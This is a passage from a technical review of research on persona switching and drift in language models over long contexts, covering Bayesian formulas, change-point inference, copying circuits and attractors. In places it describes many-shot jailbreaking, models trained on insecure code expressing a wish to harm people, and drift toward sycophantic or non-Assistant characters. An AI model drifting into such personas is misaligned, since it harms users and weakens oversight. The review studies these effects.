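| 16 | −3.0 | 5% | 12% | 2% |
| 44 | −1.0 | 26% | 49% | 12% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 87 | +1.0 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 128 | +2.5 | 92% | 97% | 82% |

The first example adds 0.75 to the log-odds, but the 64th adds only 0.047. If every example added as much as the first, the switch would come after eight examples. Because the evidence grows so slowly near the switch, a small change in the prior moves the switch substantially. Raising the prior log-odds by one unit reduces N* to about 44, and lowering them by one unit increases it to about 87.

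With an empty context, the models with b = −5 and b = −7 both give the persona's answer less than 1% of the time, so they would be hard to tell apart. But the model with b = −5 switches after half as many examples. The gap widens for behaviors that start out less likely. When α is 0.5, doubling b from −6 to −12 quadruples N* to 256.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five questionnaires. Three cover the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and two cover the views that morality is baseless and that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model cannot match the persona by always giving the same answer. The researchers put up to 128 questions with the persona's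 answers in the context and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question. The design follows earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples in the context weakens the limits set by training.

The results are therefore about agreement with statements. They do not show that a model would act on the views it agrees with.

The main tests used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model and questionnaire, the researchers tested every combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths, averaging the results over 100 random contexts each time. They fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages. To check the fit, they left out a few neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing results from the rest.

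| Model | Correlation with held-out behavior | Correlation with observed switch points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Fitting 725 results with only four numbers is strong evidence that examples and steering add together in the log-odds. It is a weaker test of prediction than the correlations suggest, because the fit had already used every context length for the same model and questionnaire, at other steering strengths. It did not have to extrapolate from short contexts to long ones, as a forecast made during a session would. A high correlation between predicted and observed switch points also doesn't mean the predictions are accurate, since they could all be too early by the same proportion.

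The formula also worked in some other settings. For Llama-3.1-70B, the held-out correlation was again 0.98, though this larger model began to match the personas after only a few examples. For personas that were likely from the start, such as one with an interest in science, it was 0.87. In a task without personas, the model had to learn to label financial news with the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. This took many more examples, and the correlation was 0.96. All these models are far smaller and older than those now run as long-lived agents, and Bigelow and colleagues leave more capable models to future work.

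The fits also describe averages over 100 contexts, so the smooth curve, like the pooled card-sorting scores, does not show how narrow the transition is within one session. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than raw data, and compare this with crowds whose combined judgments are close to optimal although the individual judgments are not.

### Signs of a posterior inside the network

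These tests measured only the models' outputs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for probabilities in the activations. They gave six open models long strings of letters from simple random processes. Each process moves among a few hidden states, and its current state affects which letter comes next. An ideal observer who cannot see the state keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every letter.

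The researchers calculated these probabilities and tried to recover them from the models' activations with linear regression. Across 40 processes, the regression at its best layer explained between 83% and 99% of the variation at held-out positions. When they shuffled the probabilities, it explained almost nothing. The models also used this information. Overwriting the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated set of probabilities made the models' predictions much worse, while other targeted edits to the same part left them about as good as before.

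This shows that a language model can build up something close to a posterior from its context alone, even for processes it is unlikely to have met in training. A persona switch differs because it requires the model to judge which of several processes is producing the text, whereas here the probabilities concern the changing state of a single process. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well, and the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their predictions settled. Even then, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a simple method that uses only the last three to five letters. The activations contained more information about the hidden state than the output reflected, so a model's behavior may lag behind its internal posterior.

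### Characters as hypotheses

The belief dynamics formula doesn't explain where the hypotheses come from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives Anthropic's fullest answer. A language model first trains on a huge body of text by predicting what comes next. To do this well, it has to represent the people and characters who wrote or appear in that text, including their goals, moods and styles. Further training on dialogues then refines one character, called the Assistant. When people use a chatbot, they mostly interact with this character, much as a reader meets a character in a novel rather than its author.

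Marks and colleagues give no formula, but the two accounts are compatible. Dialogue training would make the Assistant initially much more probable than any other character, which corresponds to a strongly negative b for each of the others. The context could still supply enough evidence to make one of them more probable than the Assistant.

Some of their best evidence comes from training. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests have gone on to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this as inference about character: someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so each training example favors a malicious Assistant over a helpful one. The broader change does not appear when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the example is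 about equally likely under both hypotheses. This puts the log likelihood ratio close to zero, and the code is no longer evidence of malice.

Other evidence bears more directly on drift within a conversation. Marks and colleagues cite research on "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Training, system prompts and examples in the context all move a model along the same directions, as we would expect if all three supply evidence about the same set of characters. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant along this direction, and it behaved less like the Assistant as a result.

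They count the shopkeeper in the blue blazer as another example. Many of the characters in the training text are human, so a model sometimes portrays the Assistant as human. The rival hypothesis in that case would be the mistaken belief that the Assistant is human, and the agent could hold it while still trying to run the shop.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior this picture explains. At one extreme, all of a model's goal-directed behavior comes from a character it is simulating. At the other, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which dialogue training creates a "router", a mechanism that chooses which character appears. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, for instance, the router might change characters whenever a user seemed bored, even though no character had the goal of keeping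 users engaged. Such a model could switch abruptly because it had learned when to switch, without gathering evidence that a different character was speaking.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that a trained assistant does more than predict text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model chose the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the same model before its dialogue training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. They also discuss a strict theory in which training only changes the probabilities of characters the model already knew, and they consider it somewhat too strong.

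The persona selection model also doesn't specify how quickly a change happens or how much evidence each message provides. Nor does it specify whether a language model switches from one character to another at a threshold or blends them in changing proportions. It makes the hypotheses in the belief dynamics formula more plausible, but the evidence that the switch point can be calculated still comes mainly from the questionnaires.

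### Beyond two hypotheses and equal examples

Bigelow and colleagues name the restriction to two hypotheses as a limitation of their model, and it affects what the switch point means. Suppose a language model's context makes a rival persona 40% probable, the Assistant 35%, and a mixture of other characters 25%. The rival is already the most probable character, so a language model that acts on its most probable hypothesis has switched. Yet the log-odds of the rival against everything else are ln(0.40/0.60), or about −0.41, and because this is negative, the formula implies that the switch has not happened yet.

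A second difficulty is that the evidence in ordinary text is uneven. Every example in a questionnaire experiment has the same form and favors the same persona, so it makes sense to count examples. In a real conversation, one message may be strong evidence for a new character, the next may be evidence against it, and twenty more may have no bearing on it, so the log-odds could be almost anywhere after a given number of messages. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, say that evidence in free text is harder to model directly because it varies so much from text to text.

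The researchers instead tracked the beliefs directly. Llama-3.1-8B read short stories, and after each sentence they asked it to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. A linear readout of the activations, taken before the model saw the rating question, predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Related emotions also moved together. Steering the model toward sadness raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. If personas behave the same way, steering a model away from one character will also change the probabilities of similar characters, so a single a·m term for one hypothesis will miss part of the effect.

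Bigelow and colleagues describe these ratings as changing relatively smoothly over the course of a story. But a model can change its judgment of someone else's story without changing how it behaves, so the experiment does not show whether a model's own persona would change as smoothly under such mixed evidence or flip as it did in the questionnaires.

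## Second view: the model infers that its situation has changed

A language model may also switch because recent text suggests that something has changed, such as who is typing or what the task is. The model would then give the older text less weight, like the learner that allowed for a changing coin.

This view differs from the first on how long a switch takes after a long stable stretch and how hard the switch is to undo.

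### How much evidence it takes to switch back

Suppose each message in a conversation adds 1 to the log-odds of one of two personas, A or B. The early messages all favor A, and the later ones all favor B. The table compares three learners that start at even odds. The first assumes that a single persona is behind the whole conversation. The second assumes a 2% chance before each message that the persona has changed, as in the earlier coin example, except that here the persona can also change back. The third gradually forgets old messages by shrinking its log-odds by 10% before adding each new one.

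| Messages favoring A | Messages needed to switch to B: one persona throughout | Persona may change | Steady forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| 200 | 201 | 4 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 2,001 | 4 | 7 |

The same numbers apply to switching back from B to A. If the first learner has just switched to B, one or two messages for A will bring it back, but once B leads by 2,000 messages, switching back takes about 2,000. The learner that expects change never needs more than four. If language models work like that learner, a short correction can repair drift even after hours of it, but a few more messages can undo the correction, and a long record of good behavior offers little protection against drift.

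Forgetting can look much like an inferred change, as in the card-sorting experiments, which makes most experiments harder to interpret. The two differ during a long stable stretch. A learner that forgets 10% at each step never relies on much more than the last ten observations, while one that infers changes can keep pooling evidence until an unexpected observation arrives.

### Transformers trained on rules that change

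Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences whose rule changes partway. Each sequence had 30 input-output pairs. Each output was a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise, and the network had to work out the weights from earlier pairs to predict the next output. The weights changed at a random point between the 10th and 20th pair during training, and always after the 12th pair in the tests.

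The researchers gave the networks four levels of information about the timing, using a signal attached to each item's position:

- No information: the network received no signal.
- Known window: the signal marked the interval in which the change would fall.
- Known in advance: the signal gave the exact change point from the start.
- Known afterward: the signal gave the change point only once the change had happened.

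Before the change, the network given the exact change point in advance made the smallest errors, because the others had to account for the possibility that the rule had already changed. At the change, every network's error jumped. The network with advance notice did about as well as one that had seen no data, since it had dropped the old weights but had no data yet on the new ones. The other three were still using the old weights, and their errors were almost ten times as large. One pair later, the network notified after the change had caught up with the one notified in advance. The remaining two needed several more pairs. They recovered at a similar pace because every training sequence changed within the same window, so the network without a signal could learn the window from training.

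Dudley and colleagues compared the known-window network with a Bayesian average over possible change points. Like Adams and MacKay's method, this average weights the prediction for each change point by its probability. The network's errors closely tracked those of the average, so fast recovery doesn't require model selection. The researchers also proved that a transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired, but not that training will produce such a transformer.

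A model can infer that its situation has changed and still use what came before. In another test, the new weights were nearly the negative of the old ones. The network with a known change point used the old pairs to predict the new rule about as well as a Bayesian method that was given the relationship between the old and new weights. By analogy, a chatbot that inferred a new speaker might keep the facts of the conversation and drop only the tone.

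These results show that transformers can learn to handle change when their training requires it. Every training sequence contained exactly one change, so a change was always to be expected. The tests did not vary the length of the stretch before the change or return to the old rule, so they do not check the two predictions in the table that matter most for drift.

Knowing when changes will happen can also help a pretrained model. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes that affected infectious diseases in Thailand, and its errors fell by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before a change. An agent is in a similar position when its user announces a new goal, but is more like the network with no signal when it must notice the change from the conversation.

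### Ordinary language models and sudden change

Sarfati and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B, which had no special training on changing sequences. They gave it 1,000 numbers from a bell curve with an average of 300, then switched without notice to an average of 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The model's predicted average quickly settled near 700. But the model also became highly uncertain, spreading its probability over a wide range of numbers, and its predicted standard deviation took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

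A learner with perfect memory that assumed a single fixed source would pool all the numbers. After 100 new ones it would predict an average of about 336, and it would need 1,000 new ones to reach 500. Llama-3.2-1B adapted far faster, which rules out that combination of perfect memory and a fixed source assumption.

The result doesn't rule out steady forgetting, which also produces a temporary widening. When a forgetful learner has 90% of its weight on the new numbers, its average is already 660, but its spread is still about 156. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) argues that forgetting describes language models well. The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on sequences of 100 observations, such as rolls of a loaded die whose favored face changed after the 50th roll. They fitted a discount factor, which shrinks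 the influence of past evidence at every step. Every model's factor was below 1, the value that would mean perfect memory. Models trained to follow instructions forgot faster than their base versions.

Zhang and colleagues compared a learner that forgets with one that remembers perfectly, but not with one that infers changes. Forgetting and inferring changes would be hard to tell apart with only one change per sequence. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' activations fell into two clusters, one from before the change and one from after it. Any model whose activations reflect recent observations could produce these clusters, whether or not it had inferred a change.

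Repeated changes are a better test because a learner that forgets at a constant rate should take equally long to adapt each time. Sarfati and colleagues gave the model ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, with the average alternating between 300 and 700. The model adapted faster at later switches and moved more directly from one prediction to the other. This suggests that it had learned something about the pattern of changes, though it may also have been recognizing a distribution it had already seen. The result is also some of the clearest evidence that a language model can switch in both directions. Because every block had the same length, the experiment doesn't show whether a longer block would have slowed the next switch.

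Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested whether a single error could lead people and models to revise a whole set of learned answers. Participants saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf", chose left or right, and learned whether they had won money. Occasionally, the correct answer for every word reversed without warning. A participant who infers the reversal from the first error can answer the next word correctly without having seen it under the new rule, while one who learns each word separately will get each one wrong after a reversal.

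Both patterns occurred. Zeng and Wang classified sessions by accuracy on the trial after the first error. In the sessions classified as showing inference, people were right more than 90% of the time on that trial and models about 80%, though this sharp recovery is partly due to the sorting. In the other sessions, performance recovered slowly. The frequency of inference sessions is more informative. They were rarer in language models than in people, and among open models they were more common in larger ones. A training method that encouraged the higher layers to represent the current rule separately from the words made inference sessions 2.7 times as common.

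Other tests of ordinary language models have produced conflicting results. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the correct way to match cards (by color, shape or number) changes without notice after a run of correct answers. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that a Gemini model and an OpenAI model achieved the highest median number of correct matches. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a text version of the task and found every model substantially less accurate than people. Those models kept applying the old rule just as often after more exposure to the new one. Fast adaptation seems to depend on the model and the task. All the models in these two studies are now old.

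### From sequences to stories and conversations

In these tasks, the source or rule changes at a definite moment. Stories are closer to ordinary conversation because their evidence is mixed. Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate a story's emotions after every sentence. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, discovers frightened creatures there and rescues them. The model's happiness rating dropped and its sadness rating rose, then both reversed by the end. Plotted in two dimensions, the ratings moved from a positive region to a negative one and back.

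The model's rating fell despite the cheerful opening and recovered despite the gloomy middle. This fits the idea that new events reduce the weight of old ones, but it is weak evidence. The stories were short, so little evidence had built up on either side. The question was also about the story as a whole, and a rescue is good evidence of a happy story even for a reader who gives earlier events their full weight. The researchers recorded the model's average rating, which could have hidden a brief phase of high uncertainty like the one in the number experiment.

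Earlier conversation can also continue to influence a model. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), researchers pressured models in conversation to accept a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers shuffled the options and gave them new letters, the models still chose the same wrong answer 55% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. They chose the old letter only about as often as chance would predict, so they were repeating the answer's content rather than its letter.

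This counts against the idea that models readily discount whatever is old. It doesn't refute the change-point explanation, though, because new letters are no reason to think the earlier argument is no longer relevant. A direct test would add clear signs of a new situation and vary how long the pressure had lasted.

A model's expectation of how often a persona changes would have to come from training. Ordinary text often changes speaker or topic, while dialogue training mostly shows one consistent Assistant. A model might therefore infer a new topic from one message but need much more evidence to infer a new character. None of these experiments measured that expectation, so a hazard rate estimated from dice or number sequences may be of little use for predicting when a chatbot's character will change.

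On this view, a model that infers a new situation may treat system prompt instructions written for the old one as out of date, even though they are still in its context. This would look like instructions losing influence as the context grows, but it would follow a particular event and could happen early in a conversation.

### When predictions change but decisions do not

The learners described so far could use every hypothesis without penalty. Li and colleagues studied a learner that incurs a penalty for considering a new kind of rule. In their game, each of 16 positions has one of two labels. The learner starts with rules that have a single boundary, so all positions from some point upward have one label and those below have the other. The true rule may instead be an interval, in which the label changes back at a higher position. Each observed label has an 8% chance of being wrong.

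When a label doesn't fit, the learner can keep its current rules, wait for another observation, "patch" one position by recording it separately, or "expand" by adding interval rules to its predictions. Patching carries a small penalty, and expanding carries a larger one. The learner's score is the sum of the log probabilities it assigned to the labels that came up, minus its penalties.

An interval explains any number of misfits at the top end with one rule, while a list of exceptions grows with each misfit, so the interval soon becomes more probable. The log-odds of the interval start at −1.38 and rise by about 2.75 for each of the first two positions that repeatedly misfit. After one such position, the interval is about four times as probable as an exception.

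Expanding may still not be worth the price. A patch already handles the position that misfit, so an interval rule helps only at other positions it covers. Expanding beats patching when

n × g × H > price of expanding − price of a patch

Here n is the number of positions that the interval predicts and no patch covers, g is the average loss per round from getting one of them wrong, and H is the number of rounds left. By Li and colleagues' figures, if the penalty for expanding is 5.5 higher than for a patch, expanding with two misfitting positions is worthwhile only if at least about 28 rounds remain. With five, about ten rounds are enough. When to expand therefore depends on the penalty and the number of rounds left as well as on the evidence.

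Li and colleagues then tested 13 versions of open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At points in the game where an ideal player would expand, they gave each model the same preceding text and asked it either to choose an action or to predict the label at a position it had not seen. The predictions had moved toward those of the interval rule at 53% to 65% of these points. Yet expanding was almost never the most probable action for ten of the models. For the other three, it was the most probable action at about half of the points, but no more often when their predictions had moved.

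The models seem to have responded to the misfits by weakly adjusting the familiar single-boundary rule, rather than adopting the interval rule. Adopting an interval would change predictions only above its upper end, but the models also changed their predictions well below it, as a learner might if it thought the single boundary had moved.

Two steps were missing between prediction and decision: working out how much expanding would gain per round, and weighing that gain against the price and the number of rounds left. When the researchers stated the gain, most models chose to expand more often as it rose, but largely ignored the price and the rounds left. Three models that could reason at length before answering weighed all of these in roughly the right proportions, but only when the gain was in the prompt. When given only the observations, Qwen 3 8B was the only one of the three to finish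 its reasoning, and it still failed to work out what expanding was worth.

Small transformers trained on the game learned from their scores alone when to expand, so the gap isn't a basic limit of the architecture. Their training also determined the prior probability of intervals implied by their predictions. Further training without any interval games reduced it from 25% to less than one in ten million, and a few hundred steps on the original mix restored it.

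A drifting agent rarely faces a stated penalty for switching hypotheses, so these results don't predict when it will act differently. They do show that a model's predictions and its chosen action can be inconsistent in the same context. An agent that still acts as usual may already be making different predictions about its situation.

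## Third view: copying and feedback produce the switch

Much of the evidence for the first two views consists of curves that stay flat, rise steeply and flatten again. A process with no hypotheses can produce the same shape. Suppose a network has a default next word, and each earlier match in the context adds a fixed amount to the score of an alternative word. The network converts the gap between the two scores into a probability with the same S-curve that converts log-odds. If the default starts 4.16 ahead and each match adds 2.08, the alternative catches up after two matches, as the repeating rule did in the coin example, even though the network represents neither a coin nor a rule.

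The belief dynamics formula would fit such a network too. A transformer splits a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it reads, so each further match probably adds less than the one before. Copying could therefore explain why later examples count for less, which Bayes' rule does not explain. The formula might predict where the switch happens, but γ would measure how strongly the network copies, rather than how strong the evidence is.

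### How induction heads copy

An attention head is one of the many small units through which a transformer moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads that continues repeated text. Suppose the context contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again. The circuit works as follows:

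1. **Record.** A previous-token head in an early layer adds information about each token's predecessor to that token's activations. The activations at "bird" now include the fact that "apple" came just before.
2. **Search.** At the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer looks for positions whose recorded predecessor matches the current token. It finds "bird".
3. **Copy.** The induction head raises the probability of "bird" as the next token.

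The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. It can also reproduce whole passages, because each copied token becomes the current token and leads to the next one.

An agent that drifts rarely repeats itself word for word, so exact copying could explain only part of its behavior. Olsson and colleagues also propose a "fuzzy" version, in which the head matches similar tokens, such as a word and its translation. They suggest that such circuits carry out most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They rate their evidence as strong for small attention-only models, but only moderate and correlational for large models.

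Later experiments limit the claim. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs, the two models scored about the same, at 19.5% and 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, the model with weak copying did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

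Parts of the network other than induction heads also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small models it examines. Switching off the strongest one clearly impaired copying in three of them, but switching off the block of ordinary neurons in the same layer did at least as much damage.

### The graph task

One task has become the main test of whether models infer structure or copy. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words without showing it the grid. They then measured how much probability the model gave to valid next words.

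Accuracy improved slowly at first, then much faster after a critical amount of context. The model's activations also changed. When Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the words formed a recognizable grid. They measured this with Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighboring words, which is lower when neighbors are closer together. Energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb rapidly. They concluded that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict.

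They also considered copying. A model that remembers a word perfectly after seeing it once or twice would have improved along a different curve from Llama's. This rules out perfect recall, but not a circuit that copies weakly at first and more strongly as matches accumulate. The critical amount of context grew with the size of the graph, which fits both explanations, because a model that copies also needs more context to encounter every word in a larger graph.

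In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that the model needs no map of the grid. Any word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbor of "apple", so repeating one of those words always gives a valid answer. He tested this by switching off some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads.

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
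| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |

Arditi explains the grid in the activations as a side effect of previous-token heads, which mix each word's activations with those of the word before it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbor. He started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbors' vectors, and this single step made a grid appear in the plot. He acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

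The grid does seem to contribute to the predictions. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions in the activations that best captured the grid, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random directions had no effect. The drop added to the one from switching off the two strongest copying heads, so the two changes did not simply duplicate each other.

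But a model can hold such a map without being able to use it for much else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models similar walks. The models predicted well when they continued the walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a separate reply, although their activations encoded the graph just as well. They also struggled to learn rules such as "answer with the word two steps down". Several models learned these rules far better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rules themselves were not the main obstacle.

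### Two graphs in one context

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, made two structures compete. They gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating stretches of walks on a 16-word grid, which has 24 connections, and a 16-word ring, which has 16. They fitted a version of the belief dynamics formula in which a graph's prior log-odds depend on its complexity:

b = b₀ − λC

Here b₀ is a baseline shared by both graphs, C is the number of bits needed to list a graph's connections (96 for the grid and 64 for the ring), and λ is the penalty per bit. They expected λ to be about zero if the model was copying, because induction heads treat all graphs alike. The fitted λ was positive, and the model needed less context to learn the ring. The grid's switch point also came later as the ring's share of the context increased.

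A copier could produce both results. In 960 steps, a walk on the ring makes each possible move about 30 times, compared with 20 times on the grid, so a circuit that copies more strongly after more repetitions would learn the ring sooner. Giving more of the context to the ring also leaves fewer grid moves to copy. With only two graphs, a positive λ shows that the grid had the lower fitted prior, but not why. In one condition, b₀ stopped at the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues say may have biased the estimate of λ toward zero.

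They also found that when the two graphs used the same 16 words and filled equal shares of the context, both shapes appeared in the network's activations, in separate sets of directions. They argue that copying would have left a single blend. Applying Arditi's mixing step to the same alternating walks would be a useful check.

One of their measurements changed in the opposite direction. They report that the ring's energy rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens, and present this as the geometry and the behavior changing together. By their own definition, lower energy means that neighbors are closer, so the rise means slightly worse alignment with the graph. The change is also smaller than the uncertainty of 0.076 they give for the second figure.

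They used activation patching to test whether the activations control the output. They ran the model on two walks that ended at the same word, one on each graph, and copied the activations at the final word from the first run into the second. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a full shift to the preferences for the first graph, the effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30. Llama has 32 layers, so by layer 30 the activations at the final word largely determine the prediction, regardless of how the model computed it.

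In the later layers, patching also favored connections the second walk had never shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against simple replay. But the first walk could have shown those connections, so the patched activations may have carried a prediction the first run had copied.

Steering gives better evidence for a general signal about the type of graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues built a steering vector from the difference between grid walks and ring walks and applied it to new ring walks. At a strength of five, it produced 45% of the full change in preference, while a random vector of the same size produced 2%. The vector had much less effect on connections missing from the context. They conclude that copying and inferred structure operate together. Their results are compatible with this, but the evidence for copying is stronger because switching off the copying heads removes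 most of the model's accuracy.

### What the martingale test rules out

Other researchers have tested whether in-context learning could be Bayesian at all. They use exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian learner that believes the data are exchangeable must make the same prediction for the next flip as for a much later one, given the same observed flips. If it generates the flips in between itself, its prediction for the later flip must still be the same on average.

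For example, a learner who starts with every bias equally likely and sees seven heads and three tails gives the next flip an 8/12 chance of heads, or 66.7%. Suppose it invents a flip by drawing from this prediction. Two-thirds of the time it draws heads, and its estimate rises to 9/13. The rest of the time it draws tails, and its estimate falls to 8/13. The average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 66.7%

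Statisticians call a process with this property a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for it by having models, all now long out of date, continue a data set and checking whether their predictions shifted systematically as they went. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records written in words.

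Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They accept that a language model could only approximate Bayesian learning and that small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore kept the continuations fairly short and looked for failures too large to be ordinary approximation error.

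Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that the size of the error matters more than its existence. They measured how many more bits a model's predictions required than an exact Bayesian's, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. After 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits per prediction on coin flips and 0.039 on a four-way choice. The excess was larger, 0.131 bits after 100 examples, when the model had to continue a noisy linear relationship between numbers. They traced much of the models' sensitivity to order to positional encoding, which represents each token's position in a transformer's input. Restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variation between orderings about 21-fold.

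The martingale failures therefore refute the claim that these models perform exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but not the claim that they approximate it. The failures also don't count against the second view's Bayesian learner who expects change, because such a learner should predict the next flip and the hundredth flip differently. They don't count against the belief dynamics formula either, since it discounts later examples and doesn't assume exact inference.

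Chlon and colleagues' reply leaves two gaps. They scored predictions after real data, but many of the failures Falck and colleagues found arose as a model read more of its own output. Close agreement with Bayes on simple data also doesn't rule out copying. Counting how often each outcome has occurred and adding one to every count is a Bayesian rule, and the models' predictions were about as close to it as to Chlon and colleagues' Bayesian reference rule. Small transformers can learn to do this kind of counting with copying circuits. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes heads that compute accurate next-token probabilities from how often each pair of tokens occurs in the context. In such a network, copying carries out the inference. Average accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, so the experiments in *Learning Source Structure* (2026) change the data source in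 specific ways to test further consequences of Bayesian prediction.

### When outputs become inputs

In a long session, a growing share of the context is the model's own writing. That writing may act as evidence about who is speaking, or as text to copy.

Under these conditions, even exact inference can reach near certainty without any outside information. Take the coin learner after one group of heads, tails, tails, when the repeating rule had a probability of 11%. Suppose it now writes the next flips itself, drawing from its averaged predictions and treating each flip as fresh evidence. In about 11% of runs, it will happen to keep following the rule, become certain of it and repeat it forever. In the others, it will break the pattern and eliminate the rule. The average probability across runs stays at 11%, as the martingale property requires, but every run ends in near certainty. An ideal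 reasoner would know that it had written the flips itself and would learn nothing from them. A model trained to predict text may not distinguish its own output from outside evidence.

Copying can also shift the average. A joke in one reply gives the model something to imitate, while a reply without one may not. If a joke raises the chance of further jokes by more than its absence lowers it, the habit will spread in most runs. Each new joke gives the model more to copy, so the habit could stay rare for many turns and then take over quickly.

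A model run repeatedly on its own output can settle into what researchers call an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach and then stay near. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites research in which a model that kept paraphrasing its last paraphrase ended up alternating between two versions. It also cites Anthropic's report that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's warmth with slightly more warmth.

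### Attractors in debates between models

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates on 20 controversial topics. In each debate, one model supported a statement and another opposed it for 20 turns. The two sides were copies of the same model in some debates and different models in others. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the remaining differences reflected how the models argued.

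They scored each model by the average squared distance from its final replies to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own final replies. The scores of eight models ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping interpret scores above 1 as a sign that each model ends in a region of its own. But their formula can't produce a score below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first set, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centers, so

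score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between centers) / own spread

Two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The researchers' repeated runs are more convincing. Selected models returned to similar regions when the researchers ran the debates three times. Models still moved toward separate regions when neither side had a position to defend.

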